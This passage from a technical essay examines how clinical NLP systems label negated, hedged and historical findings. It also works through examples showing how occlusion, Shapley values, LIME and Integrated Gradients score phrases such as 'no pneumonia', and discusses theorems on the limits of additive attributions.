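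The 2010 labels lose more information, because they can only mark the stroke as "associated with someone else", which leaves out both the doubt and the time. When two labels fit, the challenge's rules give priority to "associated with someone else". That was therefore the correct label for the strokes in "no bleeds or strokes in other family members", although they are also absent. Clark and colleagues lost points on eight problems like this because their system labelled them absent, which was also true. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* gives another example, in which a patient denied "dyspnea on exertion" (breathlessness during effort) and the label was "conditional". A count of the conditional problems in these notes would include this one, even though the patient said he didn't have it.

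A single scale from absent through possible to present can work reasonably well for labels that cover only presence and certainty. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* (2025) uses five steps, from "definitely absent" to "definitely present".

Time does not fit on that scale, because a single scale cannot rank the same two phrases in opposite orders. "Possible pneumonia" is stronger evidence than "history of pneumonia" that the patient has pneumonia now, but weaker evidence that the patient has ever had it.

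Whose condition it is doesn't fit on the scale either. "Mother had a stroke" isn't evidence that the patient hasn't had one, so it shouldn't go in the same place as "no stroke". Putting it at the bottom would also give "mother had a stroke" and "mother had no stroke" the same position, and a doctor assessing the patient's inherited risk needs to tell them apart.

Some mentions are hard to place on a scale of certainty. A doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" on a scan request is giving the reason for the test and hasn't yet judged how likely pneumonia is. Du and colleagues give such mentions their own certainty level, separate from "possible".

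A classifier with one output for current pneumonia has to reduce all four columns of the table to one number, so its heat map may give "history of" and "possible" the same colour.

Software for clinical notes often labels different properties of a finding separately. According to its *Overview of Assertion*, the open-source program Apache cTAKES checks separately whether a finding is negated, uncertain or conditional, and whether it belongs to someone other than the patient. It also has a category for generic mentions, such as "diabetes" in "gave pt a diabetes brochure". A hospital system described in *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (2025) records time separately but puts "affirmed", "negated" and "suspected" in the same field.

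Separate fields can contradict each other. *Structure of Health Information With Different Information Models* points out that FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, allows a condition to be both active and refuted.

### How well language models assign the labels

Kocaman and colleagues tested several systems on a smaller version of the 2010 test set. GPT-4o received instructions and label definitions but no training on the challenge's notes. The other two models in the table, Llama 3.1 8B (a small general language model) and BioBERT (an older, much smaller model for biomedical text), were both trained on those notes. The scores are F1.

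| Label | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | BioBERT, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 93.7 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Absent | 89.1 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Possible | 69.2 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Hypothetical | 67.7 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| Conditional | – | – | 59.0 |
| Associated with someone else | 80.5 | 94.3 | 91.3 |

GPT-4o did worse than the 2010 winner on every class except "possible". The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The data licence did not allow the researchers to send the notes to a cloud service, so they first replaced private details and medical terms, which may have made the notes harder to interpret. They also merged the conditional problems into the hypothetical class for GPT-4o, and they work for John Snow Labs, which sells competing software. But the trained models' large lead on hypothetical problems makes sense, because the label depends partly on conventions that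 a model can easily learn from examples, such as counting pain mentioned in a prescription as hypothetical.

The 2026 benchmark shows a similar weakness in handling doubt. Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the finding in each of 500 short excerpts from hospital notes and pathology reports, with 100 excerpts for each of five levels.

| Level | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Certainly absent | 94.6 |
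| Probably present | 72.2 |
| Possibly present | 67.0 |
| Indeterminate | 83.1 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | 76.1 |

Some of the errors may be in the benchmark. A rule-based program produced its labels, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of a sample to be correct. The boundary between "probable" and "possible" is also partly subjective. When Gemini saw two to five excerpts together, its score on "possible" rose to 76.2, perhaps because it could compare them.

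The stroke study found a bigger gap, though it had only 20 uncertain findings. GPT-4o gave the correct level of certainty for 91% of the 980 definite findings but for only 7 of the uncertain ones.

Recognising a hedge is also easier than keeping one. Du and colleagues had three models summarise notes for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Of the findings that remained in the output, 38% to 45% lost their cue and became definite statements. These figures include negated findings as well as hedged ones, and the software may have missed some paraphrases. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but at best 63% of the remaining findings kept their original level of certainty.

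On these tests, the models trained on labelled notes beat those that weren't, but being small or medical doesn't seem to matter, since the trained Llama and the trained BioBERT are almost level. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (November 2026) found the same pattern on the related task of picking out medical terms in Japanese notes. The best language model without such training scored 34, two trained BERT models scored about 84, and every trained language model with at least 13 billion parameters beat both of them.

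GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Small trained models are also faster. BioBERT labelled 100 findings in about 4 seconds on a graphics processor, while the trained Llama took almost five minutes. The main drawback of small trained models is that they need labelled data. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026) mentions an earlier project by the same group that needed 6,000 hand-labelled radiology reports.

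### Filtering findings before a model sees them

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures for billing and statistics. In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds the medical terms in a discharge summary, gives each an assertion status, and passes only the relevant terms to a second model that predicts the codes.

The status classifier did well on every class. Its F1 was 96.7 for present, 96.5 for absent, 95.6 for someone else's, 90.5 for hypothetical and 85.1 for possible, which was again the weakest. (The system has no conditional class.)

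The system deletes absent and hypothetical findings. It keeps possible diagnoses, because American coding rules for hospital inpatients count them, and puts "Possible" in front of them. It also keeps relatives' diseases and marks them as family history, which has its own codes. ConText's surveillance program threw out relatives' conditions. The right filter depends on the task, which is another reason to record the person and the certainty separately.

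This, together with the removal of normal findings and ordinary prose, cut the median summary from 1,627 words to 353 and the training time from 28.8 hours to 10.9. Accuracy fell slightly, with an F1 over all code assignments of 58.8, compared with 59.6 for a model that read the full text. When Douglas and colleagues averaged over codes, so that rare codes counted as much as common ones, the scores were 24.8 for the shortened summaries and 26.1 for the full text.

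They also trained a version that kept the absent and hypothetical findings. Its overall F1 was 0.1 lower than the filtered version's, and its average over codes was 1.2 lower. They trained each version once, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

This result is surprising because the extracted terms don't include their cues. Without the filter, "no pneumonia" would reach the coding model as "pneumonia", with no sign that the doctor had ruled it out. One likely reason this did so little harm is that discharge summaries are repetitive. A real diagnosis tends to appear several times and under informative headings, and many denied findings are symptoms that nobody would code anyway. Chapman and colleagues saw something similar in 2007. In a test on 30 reports, ConText's mistakes caused 22 of their surveillance program's 51 errors, but the program still agreed closely with physicians,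 which they attributed to repetition in the reports. A good coding score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles negation.

People can check the filtering step. If the system deletes "pneumonia" as absent, an auditor can compare that label with the sentence. A deleted finding also can't turn up later as evidence for a code. But a mistaken deletion is final, because the coding model never receives the finding.

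To show why the model chose a code, the system scores the remaining words and highlights the whole term around any high-scoring word. For example, it expands "Heart" to "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction". Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evidence more plausible but does not directly address whether it is faithful.

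## What the standard word scores give a negated phrase

Suppose a classifier reads only texts made from the words "no" and "pneumonia", and handles negation perfectly. It outputs 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", "no" and an empty text. With only four possible texts, we can work out by hand the scores the standard methods would give the note "No pneumonia".

The standard methods are occlusion, Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Each compares the model's output on the original text with its outputs on texts that lack some or all of the words. Below, *f*(*S*) is the output on a text that keeps only the words in the set *S*, and *N* is the set of all words in the original text.

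### Occlusion

Leave-one-out occlusion removes one word, keeps the rest and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing "no" from "no pneumonia" raises the output from 0 to 1, so "no" scores −1. Removing "pneumonia" leaves the output at 0, so "pneumonia" scores 0.

Both scores are correct by the definition of occlusion, because once the text contains "no", adding "pneumonia" does not change the output. But a reader who sees "pneumonia" uncoloured on a heat map could easily conclude that the classifier ignored the word. The scores also sum to −1, although the classifier gives the same output for the note and the empty text, so occlusion is not an additive attribution.

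Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of occlusion to film reviews. They scored each word by how much worse the model predicted the correct label without it, so a negative score meant that the model did better without the word. In a negative review containing "i should be enjoying this", the word "enjoying" scored −0.81. Li and colleagues attributed such errors to words like "should", which signal that the enjoyment isn't happening, but the score for "enjoying" doesn't show any connection to "should".

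### Shapley values

Occlusion tests each word only with all the other words present, while Shapley values test it with every possible subset of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

To compute them, start with an empty text and put the words back one at a time in a random order, each in its original place. Credit each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

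$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of words, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in *S* arrive before word *i*.

The two words in the note can be added in only two orders. If "no" is added first, neither word changes the output. If "pneumonia" is added first, it raises the output to 1, and "no" then lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two orders, "pneumonia" scores +0.5 and "no" scores −0.5.

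In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on Shapley values, which, unlike occlusion scores, are additive. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the baseline output is usually the model's average output or its output on a neutral input, such as an empty string.

Calculating the values exactly requires the output for every subset of the words, which means 2,048 texts for an eleven-word sentence and more than a billion for a thirty-word sentence. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

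### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of a text. It deletes random words from each copy, runs the classifier on the copies, and finds the word weights that best predict the outputs:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_n} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

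For each copy *z*, *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the copy keeps word *i* and 0 otherwise. The factor π(*z*) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are the word scores.

If all four texts in our example count equally, a word's score is the average output for the texts with that word minus the average for the texts without it. For "no", the averages are 0 and 0.5, so the score is −0.5. By the same calculation, "pneumonia" gets +0.5.

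These scores are the same as the Shapley values, but LIME also measures how well they describe the classifier. The fit explains two thirds of the variance in the outputs. It predicts 0.25 for "no pneumonia" and 0.75 for "pneumonia", where the classifier outputs 0 and 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit's accuracy, which would be a useful warning here.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME does when it draws many samples. LIME makes each altered copy of a text by picking at random how many different words to delete, then which ones. By default, it gives less weight to copies with more deletions, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how fast the weight falls.

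Their formulas let us calculate the scores for "no pneumonia" inside a long text whose other words don't affect the output. The scores vary with the bandwidth, even though the classifier stays the same. With a very wide bandwidth, they are again close to −0.5 for "no" and +0.5 for "pneumonia". At the default bandwidth, they are about −0.63 and +0.37. With a very narrow bandwidth, they approach the occlusion scores, −1 and 0, because only copies with very few deletions still count. Mardaoui and Garreau found a more extreme case in an experiment, where the score of "came" changed sign with the bandwidth. They know of no principled way to choose a bandwidth.

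By default, LIME also deletes every copy of a word at once. In a report that reads "No effusion. No fracture. No pneumonia.", it therefore gives all three uses of "no" a single score, even though each negates a different finding.

An illustration in the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues avoids the problem by showing "no fatigue" as a single piece of evidence against a flu prediction. But someone has to join the two words before LIME runs, because the version of LIME for ordinary text would score "no" and "fatigue" separately.

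### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that changes the input gradually. It moves in a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the real input *x* and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, *x* contains the embeddings of the words, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes how the method scores each number in a word's embedding, then adds up those scores to get one score for the word.

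To apply this to our example, we need outputs for words that are only partly present. A standard choice is the multilinear extension, which is the average output when each word independently stays in the text with its own probability. If "no" stays with probability *a* and "pneumonia" with probability *b*, the average output is *b*(1 − *a*), because the classifier outputs 1 only when "pneumonia" stays and "no" is removed.

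Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), *a* and *b* both equal α. The gradient is −α for "no" and 1 − α for "pneumonia", and these average −0.5 and +0.5 over the line. So Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley values.

A real network can behave differently at points between the four texts. For example, it might compute max(0, *b* − 2*a*), a kind of operation that many networks use. This gives the right output for all four texts, but it outputs 0 at every point on the straight line because "no" outweighs "pneumonia" all the way along. The gradients are 0 too, so both words score 0 and the heat map is blank, even though the classifier handles the negation correctly.

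*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) reports a similar problem in a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores when both features were on as when both were off. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method, Integrated Gradients, does not address interactions between inputs.

### An additive model with the same scores

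A second classifier scores each word separately, adding 0.5 if the text contains "pneumonia" and subtracting 0.5 if it contains "no". Its output for "no pneumonia" is 0, the same as the first classifier's. Each word always changes the output by the same amount, so the Shapley values are again −0.5 for "no" and +0.5 for "pneumonia".

| Classifier | Output for "no" | Output for "pneumonia" | Output for "no pneumonia" | Shapley value of "no" | Shapley value of "pneumonia" |
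| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" cancels the finding | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Adds fixed weights | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| "No" reverses the finding | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Subtracts 1 for "no", ignores "pneumonia" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two classifiers behave differently on each word alone. The additive one responds half as strongly to "pneumonia" as the other does, and it counts "no" as evidence of health. On a report that says "No fracture. Pneumonia.", it would output 0 and miss the disease. A reader could not learn about this behavior from the scores for "no pneumonia".

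LIME's measure of fit does distinguish the two classifiers, because a linear model fits the additive one perfectly. Occlusion also distinguishes them, because it gives "no" and "pneumonia" scores of −0.5 and +0.5 for the additive classifier and −1 and 0 for the other. But occlusion can give different classifiers the same scores. For example, a classifier that ignores "pneumonia" and outputs 1 unless the text contains "no" also gets −1 and 0.

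### When "no" reverses the output

In many models, a negation reverses the sign of the output rather than just cancelling it. For example, a sentiment classifier may give "good" a positive output and "not good" a negative one. The third row of the table shows this case, with an output of −1 for "no pneumonia" and the other outputs unchanged.

If "pneumonia" comes first, it adds 1 and "no" then subtracts 2. If "no" comes first, it changes nothing and "pneumonia" then subtracts 1. Averaged over the two orders, "no" scores −1 and "pneumonia" scores 0.

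A score of zero usually suggests that a word doesn't matter. Here "pneumonia" matters in both orders, but its effects are +1 and −1, which cancel out. The classifier in the last row ignores the word and gets the same two scores.

For any strength of negation, if the output for the full phrase is *c* and the other three outputs don't change, the Shapley value of the cue is (*c* − 1)/2 and that of "pneumonia" is (*c* + 1)/2. When *c* is 1, the cue has no effect on the output and scores 0. As *c* falls, both scores fall at the same rate. A stronger negation therefore makes "pneumonia" look less important, even though the classifier is doing more with the word.

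### Scope

The note "No fever, cough" is ambiguous. The patient may have a cough but no fever, or may have neither. Consider two classifiers that count the findings present, one for each reading. Their Shapley values are:

| What "no" covers | Output | "No" | "Fever" | "Cough" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever only | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fever and cough | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each denied finding scores +0.5 and adds −0.5 to the score of "no", while a finding outside the scope of the negation scores 1. The scores therefore depend on scope, and someone who knew that the classifier counted findings, each worth exactly 1, could work out the scope from them.

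Nobody knows in advance how much weight a real classifier gives each finding, so a score of 0.5 for "cough" could mean that "no" applies to it or that the classifier gives half as much weight to coughs as to fevers. An additive classifier can match either row exactly by using the scores as its weights.

Scores can fail to identify the scope of a negation even when we know that the classifier negates properly and how much each finding counts. In "No fever, denies cough", a correct classifier links "no" to the fever and "denies" to the cough. A faulty one could cross the links, so that "no" cancels the cough and "denies" cancels the fever. For both classifiers, each cue scores −0.5 and each finding scores +0.5. On "No fever" alone, the correct classifier outputs 0, but the faulty one outputs 1 because its "no" cancels only coughs.

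Removing words can also change the scope. Suppose the classifier correctly interprets "No fever, cough" as a cough without a fever. If the software deletes "fever" and closes the gap, the classifier receives "no cough" and may output 0. The Shapley values are then −0.67 for "no" and 0.83 for both "fever" and "cough", even though the patient has only the cough. Occlusion gives "fever" an even higher score, +1, because deleting it lowers the count from 1 to 0.

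### Time and doubt

The same calculations apply to other cues. A classifier for current disease should output 0 for "history of pneumonia" unless the note also records a current case. If we treat "history of" as one unit, it gets −0.5 and "pneumonia" gets +0.5, as with "no".

The heat map doesn't show whether the classifier distinguishes "history of" from "no". The classifier may represent past disease separately, or it may have learned to treat "history of" as another way to say "no". The word scores would be the same either way, but the difference would matter if somebody reused the model to find patients who had once had pneumonia.

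In these scores, a hedge looks like a weak negation. If the classifier outputs 0.6 for "possible pneumonia", then *c* is 0.6 in the formula above, so "possible" gets −0.2 and "pneumonia" gets +0.8. If a badly trained classifier outputs 0.6 for "no pneumonia", then "no" also gets −0.2. We would therefore expect a pale blue cue both from a classifier that handles a hedge well and from one that handles a negation badly.

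### What takes the place of a missing word

So far we have treated a removed word as absent, but a neural network still needs some input, and researchers choose it in different ways. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, delete the word. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, replace it with the token for an unknown word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding for Integrated Gradients, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they acknowledge that this isn't a valid input.

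Many models also have a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes it as a way to remove a word's meaning without giving the model unnatural input. This claim is most convincing for a model trained on masked text, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which learned to predict masked tokens at every position.

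But a model that predicts masked words well may predict the cue. In radiology reports, the word before "evidence of pneumonia" is often "no". Suppose the classifier outputs 0.5 instead of 1 when "no" is masked. The Shapley values then shrink to −0.25 and +0.25, although the classifier handles the complete note as well as before.

Lundberg and Lee originally handled missing words by defining *f*(*S*) as the average output over texts that agree with the known words. Suppose the reference texts are all reports that mention pneumonia, and three quarters of them deny it, roughly the share in the Pittsburgh reports. The average output is then 0.25. Learning that a report contains "pneumonia" leaves the average at 0.25, while learning that it says "no" lowers it to 0, so "pneumonia" gets a score of 0 and "no" gets −0.25.

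The baseline can also contain some of the words. If the baseline is "pneumonia", adding "no" lowers the output by 1, and the whole drop is assigned to "no". If the baseline is "no", adding "pneumonia" changes nothing, so both words score 0. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use a similar two-feature example to argue that such results don't contradict each other, because each baseline sets up a different comparison.

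For a denied finding, comparing the note with "pneumonia" is probably more informative than comparing it with an empty text. The scores then explain why the output is low even though the note names the disease, and −1 for "no" is a sensible explanation. With an empty baseline, the scores must nearly cancel out however the classifier works, because a good classifier gives similar outputs to a report that denies pneumonia and one that doesn't mention it. But to use "pneumonia" as the baseline, someone must first identify the negation cue, and the scores still wouldn't distinguish a classifier that negates from one that subtracts 1 for every "no".

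The choice of replacement also affects tests that remove the highest-scoring features to see how quickly the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, which explanation method scores best depends on how the test removes a feature. Setting features to zero favours Integrated Gradients and occlusion, while adding random noise favours methods that use the plain gradient.

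### Words in several pieces

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier of unsafe prompts. It follows a common procedure of scoring each token separately, then adding the scores of a word's tokens to get the word's score.

Suppose "pneumonia" in our example consists of three tokens and the classifier detects the disease only when all three are present. The Shapley formula then divides the interaction with "no" equally among four tokens. "No" gets −0.25, and the three tokens of "pneumonia" add up to +0.25. If "pneumonia" has two tokens, "no" gets −0.33 and "pneumonia" a total of +0.33.

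So "no" would look less important before a rare disease with a long name than before "cough", even if the classifier handled both the same way. Scoring whole words from the start avoids this, because the software removes all the pieces of a word together.

### Which output to explain

A classifier usually computes an unbounded score and converts it into a probability. Some explanations use the probability and others use the score, often expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). This choice can determine whether a negation appears to cancel or reverse the effect of the words it negates.

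Suppose a classifier puts the probability of pneumonia at 10% for the empty text and for "no", 90% for "pneumonia" and 0.14% for "no pneumonia". On the probability scale, the Shapley values are −0.45 for "no" and +0.35 for "pneumonia", close to the values for cancelling. On the log-odds scale, they are −4.39 and 0, which is the pattern for reversal. The results differ because 10% and 0.14% are close together as probabilities but far apart as log-odds. A heat map would therefore show "pneumonia" as clear evidence for the disease on the probability scale but leave it uncoloured on the log-odds scale.

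Some software, including that of Zafar and colleagues, explains whichever class the model predicts. For "no pneumonia" that class is "no disease", so the signs flip, with "no" getting a positive score and "pneumonia" a negative one. The heat map's colours also swap unless the software adjusts them.

A classifier with a separate output for each assertion status would allow more informative explanations. Suppose it assigns every text exactly one of five statuses, including "not mentioned" for texts that don't name pneumonia. The table gives the Shapley values of the cue and of "pneumonia", in that order.

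| Output explained | "No pneumonia" | "History of pneumonia" | "Possible pneumonia" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Absent | +0.5, +0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Past | 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Possible | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Not mentioned | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

The scores for "present" can't distinguish the three phrases, but the scores in the next three rows can. They would also show if a classifier treated "history of" as a negation, because "history of" would then have a positive score for "absent". The zero that "pneumonia" got under reversal is also no longer a problem, because the word now contributes to "absent" instead of pushing a single output both up and down.

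Testing scope also requires separate outputs for each finding. In "No fever, denies cough", the word scores for a correct classifier's "fever absent" output are +0.5 for "no" and 0 for "denies". For the faulty classifier with crossed links, the two scores are swapped. But with the 55 conditions in ConText's surveillance program and four statuses for each, a single report would have 220 heat maps.

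Even 220 maps wouldn't show whether the classifier combines "no" with "pneumonia". An "absent" output that adds 0.5 for each word gets the same scores as one that is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Telling them apart requires running the classifier on "no" alone, where the additive output is 0.5 and the other is 0.

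## What has been proved about additive scores

In the two-word example, classifiers that behave differently get identical word scores. Those classifiers are tiny and artificial, but mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some versions of the problem are unavoidable for whole families of methods. Not all of these theorems apply to negated text.

### When scores are no better than a guess

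Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, consider methods with two properties. Completeness is another name for additivity, in which the scores sum to the difference from the baseline. Linearity applies to models that are sums of simpler models, and it requires their scores to be sums too:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - f(x'), \qquad \phi_i(f+g) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(g)$$

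SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Occlusion and LIME lack completeness. For example, LIME's scores for "no pneumonia" sum to about −0.26 at the default bandwidth instead of 0.

The theorem is easier to see with a measurement than with a word. Suppose two models predict the risk of pneumonia by adding a separate contribution from each measurement. The patient's temperature is 39°C and the baseline is 37°C. In model A, the contribution of temperature rises steadily from 0 at 37°C to 0.2 at 39°C and keeps rising. In model B, it climbs to 0.3 at 38.5°C, falls to 0.2 at 39°C and keeps falling.

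A complete and linear method such as SHAP gives temperature a score of +0.2 in both models, because the score depends only on how the prediction differs between 37°C and 39°C. A slightly higher temperature would raise the predicted risk in model A but not in model B, and a doctor can't tell from the score which model she has.

The general proof works the same way. Whatever a model does near the patient's actual values, we can adjust it far away, where the baseline lies, to produce any score we choose. Models that behave in opposite ways near those values can therefore have the same scores.

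This is also why the doctor can do no better than guess. Suppose she answers "yes" with probability *p* when she sees +0.2. She is right with probability *p* on model A and 1 − *p* on model B, so whatever rule she uses, her sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, the same total she would get by tossing a coin.

The theorem requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about, and the class of possible models to include functions that bend, such as ones made of several straight pieces. Neural networks easily satisfy the second condition, but linear models don't. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so users can read that slope from the score.

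The result is also about the worst case. No rule for reading the scores works for every model in the class, but one could still work well for most models that hospitals train, if most of them resemble model A.

### Deleting, replacing and moving "no"

The theorem settles whether a score can show the effect of changing a temperature, but it leaves that question open for a word such as "no" in "No evidence of pneumonia". Most text methods treat a word as either present or removed, so there is no third value at which the model's output could depart from a straight line. If a classifier just adds a number for each word, the score of "no" is exactly the change in output that deleting "no" would cause.

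Replacing "no" with another word, such as "new" or "possible", is different. A classifier that adds a number for each word can assign any number to "new" without changing the score of "no". So the score of "no" gives no information about "New evidence of pneumonia", for the same reason that the temperature score gives none about 39.5°C. Averaging over reference texts, as SHAP often does, helps only if those texts contain "new", and even then the score reflects only the average. For Integrated Gradients, which works on continuous embeddings, the theorem also rules out conclusions about small changes to the embedding of "no".

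The simpler case of moving the word needs no theorem. Calculating Shapley values never involves rearranging the words of the text, so even someone who knew every classifier output used to calculate the scores for "No effusion, pneumonia present" could not deduce the output for "No pneumonia, effusion present".

A related result applies less well to text, though it sounds more damaging to SHAP. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone would allow. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. This remains true for a sum of trees that each use one measurement, even though SHAP then recovers each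 tree's contribution exactly. SHAP becomes informative if the depth is limited.

The proof is for tables of continuous measurements. A SHAP score depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient's. Two random patients almost never share an exact temperature, so a deep enough tree can make any predictions for other patients while keeping the scores fixed. Notes often share words, so this argument doesn't apply to them. In the two-word example, scores of −0.5 and +0.5 rule out a classifier that ignores both words, which makes them informative by this low standard.

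### How far any word scores must miss

When a classifier combines words, its Shapley values may not show what deleting a word would do. Suppose a classifier outputs −0.5 for "pneumonia", −1.5 for "no", and 0 for both "no pneumonia" and the empty text. Its Shapley values are −0.5 for "no" and +0.5 for "pneumonia", the same as for the classifier that handles negation perfectly. But deleting "no" from "no pneumonia" raises the perfect classifier's output by 1 and lowers this one's by 0.5. Classifiers with these Shapley values exist for any effect of deleting "no", so here too the scores predict that effect no better than a guess, this time because the words interact.

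A better method of choosing scores wouldn't solve this. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, ask how well any scores could predict the effects of deletions. If someone deletes a set of words *S*, the scores predict that the output will fall by the sum of the deleted words' scores. The deletion error is the gap between the prediction and what happens:

$$\mathrm{DelErr}(S) = \Bigl|\,f(N) - f(N \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\,\Bigr|$$

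The total deletion error adds this up over every possible set *S*.

You et al. apply the test to a product, one of the simplest functions that combines its inputs. It is 1 if all the words are present and 0 otherwise. An "absent" output that needs both "no" and "pneumonia" is a product of two words. Deleting either word, or both, lowers the output by 1, so each word should have a score of 1, but the two scores should also sum to 1. No pair of scores can satisfy both conditions, and the smallest possible total error over the three deletions is 1.

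For longer products, You and colleagues computed the minimum for up to 20 inputs and conjectured that it keeps growing exponentially. There is an exact formula for a product of *n* words:

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

Its derivation uses the fact that the words are interchangeable, so some best set of scores gives every word the same score *a*. Deleting *k* words then leaves an error of |1 − *ka*|, and the total error over all deletions is smallest when *a* is 1/(⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1). The formula grows almost as fast as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which confirms the conjecture.

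| Words in the product | Possible deletions | Least total error | Average error per deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially because the number of possible deletions doubles with each extra word, even though the average error per deletion falls. The top rows matter most for negation because they describe short phrases. If the "absent" output required all four words of "no evidence of pneumonia", the best possible scores would be off by an average of a third of the whole output per deletion.

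You and colleagues also define an insertion error, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of adding words to an empty input. A blank heat map, which scores every word 0, has a total insertion error of only 1 when the function is a product, however many words there are. But for sums of two products that share inputs, they found that the minimum insertion error also grew roughly exponentially up to 20 inputs.

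The "present" output for "no pneumonia" also contains two overlapping terms, since it is 1 for "pneumonia" minus 1 for "no" and "pneumonia" together. We can work out its minimum by hand. For any two words, the least total error is the size of their interaction, for deletion and insertion alike:

$$\bigl|\,f(\text{both}) - f(\text{no}) - f(\text{pneumonia}) + f(\text{neither})\,\bigr|$$

This is 1 if "no" cancels the finding, 2 if "no" reverses the output, and 0.4 if a hedge lowers the output from 1 to 0.6.

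Changing the method changes which deletions are predicted wrongly, but doesn't remove the error. When "no" cancels the finding, occlusion correctly predicts the effect of deleting either word alone, but is off by 1 for deleting the whole phrase. Shapley values are correct for the whole phrase, as completeness guarantees, but off by 0.5 for each single deletion. A reader can therefore safely use Shapley values to infer the effect of deleting all of "no pneumonia", but not of deleting only "no".

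### Why groups succeed

You et al. then allow scores for groups of inputs, where one input can belong to several groups. A group's score counts only while all its members are present, whether words are being added to an empty text or deleted.

The "absent" output needs only one group, "no" and "pneumonia" together, with a score of 1. The "present" output needs two groups: "pneumonia" alone, with a score of +1, and "no" and "pneumonia" together, with a score of −1. All the deletion and insertion errors are then zero. These scores also match the sentence's meaning much more closely, since "pneumonia" counts as evidence for the disease unless "no" accompanies it.

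A proof by You and colleagues shows that any polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of inputs that it multiplies together. Any function of words that are either present or absent can be written as such a polynomial, so suitable groups always exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are few or easy to find. A function of four words may need 15 groups, and one of thirty words may need more than a billion.

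### How the two results differ

You and colleagues describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear model, which they find unsurprising. They call their own result "significantly bleaker" because a single group of related inputs in a very simple function is enough to make the scores fail. They also say that the earlier work offers no clear way forward, while their own suggests using groups of inputs.

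I think the contrast is real but that this description undersells the earlier theorem.

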